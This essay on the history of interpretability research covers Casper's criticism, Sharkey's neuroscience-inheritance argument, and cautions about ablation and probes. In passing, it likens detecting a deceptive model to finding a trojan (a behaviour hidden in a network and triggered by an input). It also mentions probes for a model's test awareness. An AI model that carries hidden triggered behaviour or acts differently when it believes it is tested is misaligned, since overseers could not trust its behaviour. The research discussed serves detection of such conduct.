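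Neuroscientists had also taken some of these warnings from other fields. Jonas and Kording adapted Lazebnik's argument about cell biology. The corrections that remove the false brain activity from the dead salmon's scan are standard statistics, and the retina argument depends on Shannon's information theory. Interpretability researchers could have learned all of these without reading any neuroscience.

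### Casper's criticism of the safety community

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, accused interpretability researchers in the safety community of working in isolation. He described a small group, connected by personal relationships and an online forum, that often advised newcomers to start projects instead of reading widely. Casper had helped write a survey of interpretability research, and only four of its 21 subsections consisted largely of work from this community.

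Casper's main example was superposition. Machine learning researchers had studied a similar problem since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement", and others had used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition" for word vectors in 2016. Casper argued that the safety community's separate vocabulary left two groups working on the same problem without learning from each other. He acknowledged that the researchers he was criticizing knew about entanglement and that their 2022 paper discussed earlier work much more thoroughly.

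Almost all of his other examples also come from computer science. He compared explaining a network's mechanism to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification, and noted that computer scientists already knew it scales badly to large problems. He also argued that detecting a deceptive model is nearly the same technical problem as finding a trojan, a harmful behaviour deliberately hidden in a network and triggered by a particular input.

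Casper says little about neuroscience in making his case. He mentions a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe on distributed coding. He also says that a safety team's method for separating features relied on lateral inhibition, in which units suppress their neighbours. Neuroscientists had studied lateral inhibition for decades, but Casper cites AlexNet as the precedent. His criticism is therefore good evidence that the safety community neglected machine learning research, but weak evidence that it neglected neuroscience.

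Most of Casper's examples also concern concepts or methods, but one is a warning about circuits. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues found that they could make a random network perform a task just by removing some of its connections. So a part that performs a task in isolation may not perform it inside the whole network. This warning is close to neuroscience's warnings about lesions, but Casper took it from machine learning.

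Some readers defended reinvention. One argued that describing a familiar problem in a new way can help people draw conclusions they had missed from what they already know. Working out a method again also teaches the skill of developing methods. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but thought that in these cases it had caused confusion and isolation. Another reader objected that Casper was exaggerating the overlap with program synthesis, and noted that work on toy problems has often led to theories that later solved real ones.

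Reinventing an old concept is easier to defend than having to rediscover an old warning. The superposition hypothesis led researchers to try sparse autoencoders, even if the basic idea was old. But until someone rediscovers a warning, researchers keep publishing the mistake it describes. Rediscovery has still produced some useful measurements. Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, and Rushing and Nanda can measure self-repair on a single token, which has no practical equivalent in an animal.

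### Whether the field descends from neuroscience

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that looks for the causal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call it "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, for whom a paradigm is the set of theories, methods and standards that researchers in a field share. Sharkey disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that mechanistic interpretability inherited nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units.

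His evidence includes concepts such as distributed representation, in which many units together represent something. He also compares top-activating examples to Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 experiments, which recorded how single neurons in the visual cortex respond to different stimuli, and ablation to cooling or burning part of a brain. The two fields also have similar standards for what counts as a contribution. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported a unit that responded to Donald Trump, and both findings counted.

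Sharkey also describes how interpretability researchers failed to learn from neuroscientists' work on mixed selectivity, which neuroscientists had observed since perhaps 1998. Its counterpart in deep networks, the unit that responds to several unrelated things, caused a crisis when interpretability researchers began to take it seriously around 2018. By his account, they resolved the crisis in 2022 and 2023 with sparse autoencoders, a form of sparse coding, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s.

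A commenter with a neuroscience background doubted that interpretability had drawn so much from the field. The concepts on the list date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when AI, psychology and neuroscience overlapped much more. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worked for a time in a psychology department. This makes it hard to say which field these ideas belong to. The commenter also couldn't name many theoretical advances in computational neuroscience between 1990 and 2020 that had contributed to modern interpretability.

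The commenter's argument about methods is stronger. Scientists in nearly every field increase or decrease something to see what happens, so interpretability researchers would have invented ablation without neuroscience. The commenter suggests ignoring that both fields study "neurons" and asking whether they still share anything that other sciences don't. Some similarities, such as reducing activity to a few dimensions and looking for cycles in it, pass this test better than ablation does.

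The warning that removing a part doesn't reveal its function fails the same test, because Lazebnik made that point about cells. Haufe's warning about decoder weights passes more easily. It applies to any linear model, but it became important in brain imaging because researchers there read weights as maps. It also has the clearest record of being borrowed. This fits the commenter's view, since researchers can easily reach general warnings on their own but are more likely to need a source for specific ones.

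Sharkey and the commenter disagree less than they seem to. Interpretability can share its concepts with neuroscience, as Sharkey claims, even if it would have developed the same methods on its own, as the commenter claims. Sharkey also accepts that his view is partly subjective, and that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. Neither argument depends on who cited whom, so citations can't settle the disagreement.

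He doesn't consider the inheritance fortunate, because decades of computational neuroscience have produced limited progress in understanding brains. His own proposal, parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into components instead of its activations. Neuroscientists have rarely tried anything similar, and he suspects this is because the strength of biological connections is so hard to measure.

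### Papers that connect the two fields

Since 2019, several papers have deliberately brought neuroscience into the study of neural networks. Most borrow its concepts and methods. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2019) reviewed how techniques for analysing brain data could help researchers study deep networks, and how techniques developed for networks could help neuroscientists. He et al. (2024) organised methods from both fields by David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, what algorithm it uses, and how its parts carry out that algorithm. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) includes neuroscience methods for interpretability among several ways brain research might make AI safer.

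In the twentieth century, psychologists moved from studying only behaviour to studying mental representations and processes. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that current methods could bring about a similar change in the study of networks. It divides the field into semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies what operations the network performs. This division helps researchers state their claims, but it does not prevent them from mistaking information that can be decoded from a network for information that the network uses.

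Far fewer papers concentrate on neuroscience's cautions. Ivanova and colleagues (2021) wrote one about probes. It grew out of a project that brought together neuroscientists who disagreed about the use of linear models. Vilas and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to interpretability as a whole. They pointed out that criticisms of interpretability resemble problems cognitive neuroscientists had already faced, and drew lessons from the neuroscientists' responses.

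Hu and colleagues consider such frameworks too general and narrower technical advice too local. They propose one principle about measurement and five about inference:

- Measurement: every conclusion depends partly on how the researcher measured the network.
- Object of study: whether to explain a behaviour through neurons, features or circuits is itself a hypothesis to test.
- Use: information that a network represents may play no part in its computation.
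- Role: showing that a part matters doesn't show what it does.
- Organisation: knowing the roles of several parts doesn't show how they depend on one another.
- Invariance: researchers should check which parts of an explanation survive a change of conditions, and then reconsider the object of study.

The principle about invariance adds most to the earlier warnings. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which the algorithm for a task stayed fairly consistent during a language model's training, or across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. In such a case, a statement about the algorithm would remain true even though a statement about one attention head would soon become false. The principles are advice about reasoning, and a study may use only some of them, in any order. Nobody has yet shown that researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes.

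Hu and colleagues also argue that interpretability research on image networks repeated neuroscience's history, even though researchers could have learned from it. Between 1967 and 1972, neuroscientists proposed that single cells might stand for whole objects. From the 1980s, they paid more attention to information spread across populations of cells, and later to how population activity changes over time. Research on image networks similarly began, around 2014, with units that seemed to detect objects. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues questioned the importance of such units.

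The resemblance between the two fields doesn't show that network researchers ignored neuroscience. Single units are the easiest to examine in both brains and networks, so researchers would probably start with them even if they knew the neuroscience. The 2018 turning point also came from a group that drew on neuroscience. The precedent seems to have helped, since image-network researchers went from finding object-detecting units to having serious doubts about them in about four years.

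Hu and colleagues pair many warnings from neuroscience with later findings in networks, but they don't trace whether the network researchers knew the earlier work. Their own reference list shows how easily such work is missed. Its roughly 60 items include Vilas and colleagues but leave out three works that bear directly on their argument: the 2021 paper on probes, the microprocessor study, and Lindsay's proposal for testing neuroscience's tools.

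### What earlier reading would have saved

Knowing the concepts of mixed selectivity and sparse coding might have saved researchers roughly four or five years at most. Olah drew attention to units with several unrelated meanings in 2018, and sparse autoencoders became the favoured solution in 2022 and 2023. In another online discussion, a researcher named both concepts, along with the geometry of representations, as examples from neuroscience that might have saved the field some time.

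Sharkey, who helped introduce sparse autoencoders to the field, says that more familiarity with computational neuroscience might have saved some time but not "a huge amount", and that interpretability has since overtaken it as a source of relevant ideas. Some of the neglected work would also have been hard to apply. Sharkey mentions a 2013 study by Sussillo and Barak that analysed networks mechanistically with methods close to neuroscience's. Adam Shai replied that the method suits recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, and probably can't be applied to standard image networks.

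An earlier start on sparse autoencoders would also have brought their problems forward. Neuroscientists had no ready answer to unstable or wrongly recovered features.

Reading these cautions earlier might have helped more, because they apply to experiments that researchers were already doing. Researchers who knew the lesion literature would have expected other parts of a model to respond to an ablation, and might have removed attention heads in groups from the start. Neuroscience could not have supplied the whole remedy, because nobody can freeze the rest of a brain while removing one part. Its advice on probes was easier to transfer. Ivanova and colleagues observed in 2021 that nearly all probes of artificial networks were decoders, although neuroscientists routinely used encoders too and knew that the two methods suit different questions.

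However, researchers also miss warnings from their own field. Elazar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a probe can rely on any feature that happens to correlate with the label. Six years later, Devbunova found that the usual way of training a probe for test awareness still produced one that classified text as a test when it was only formatted like one.
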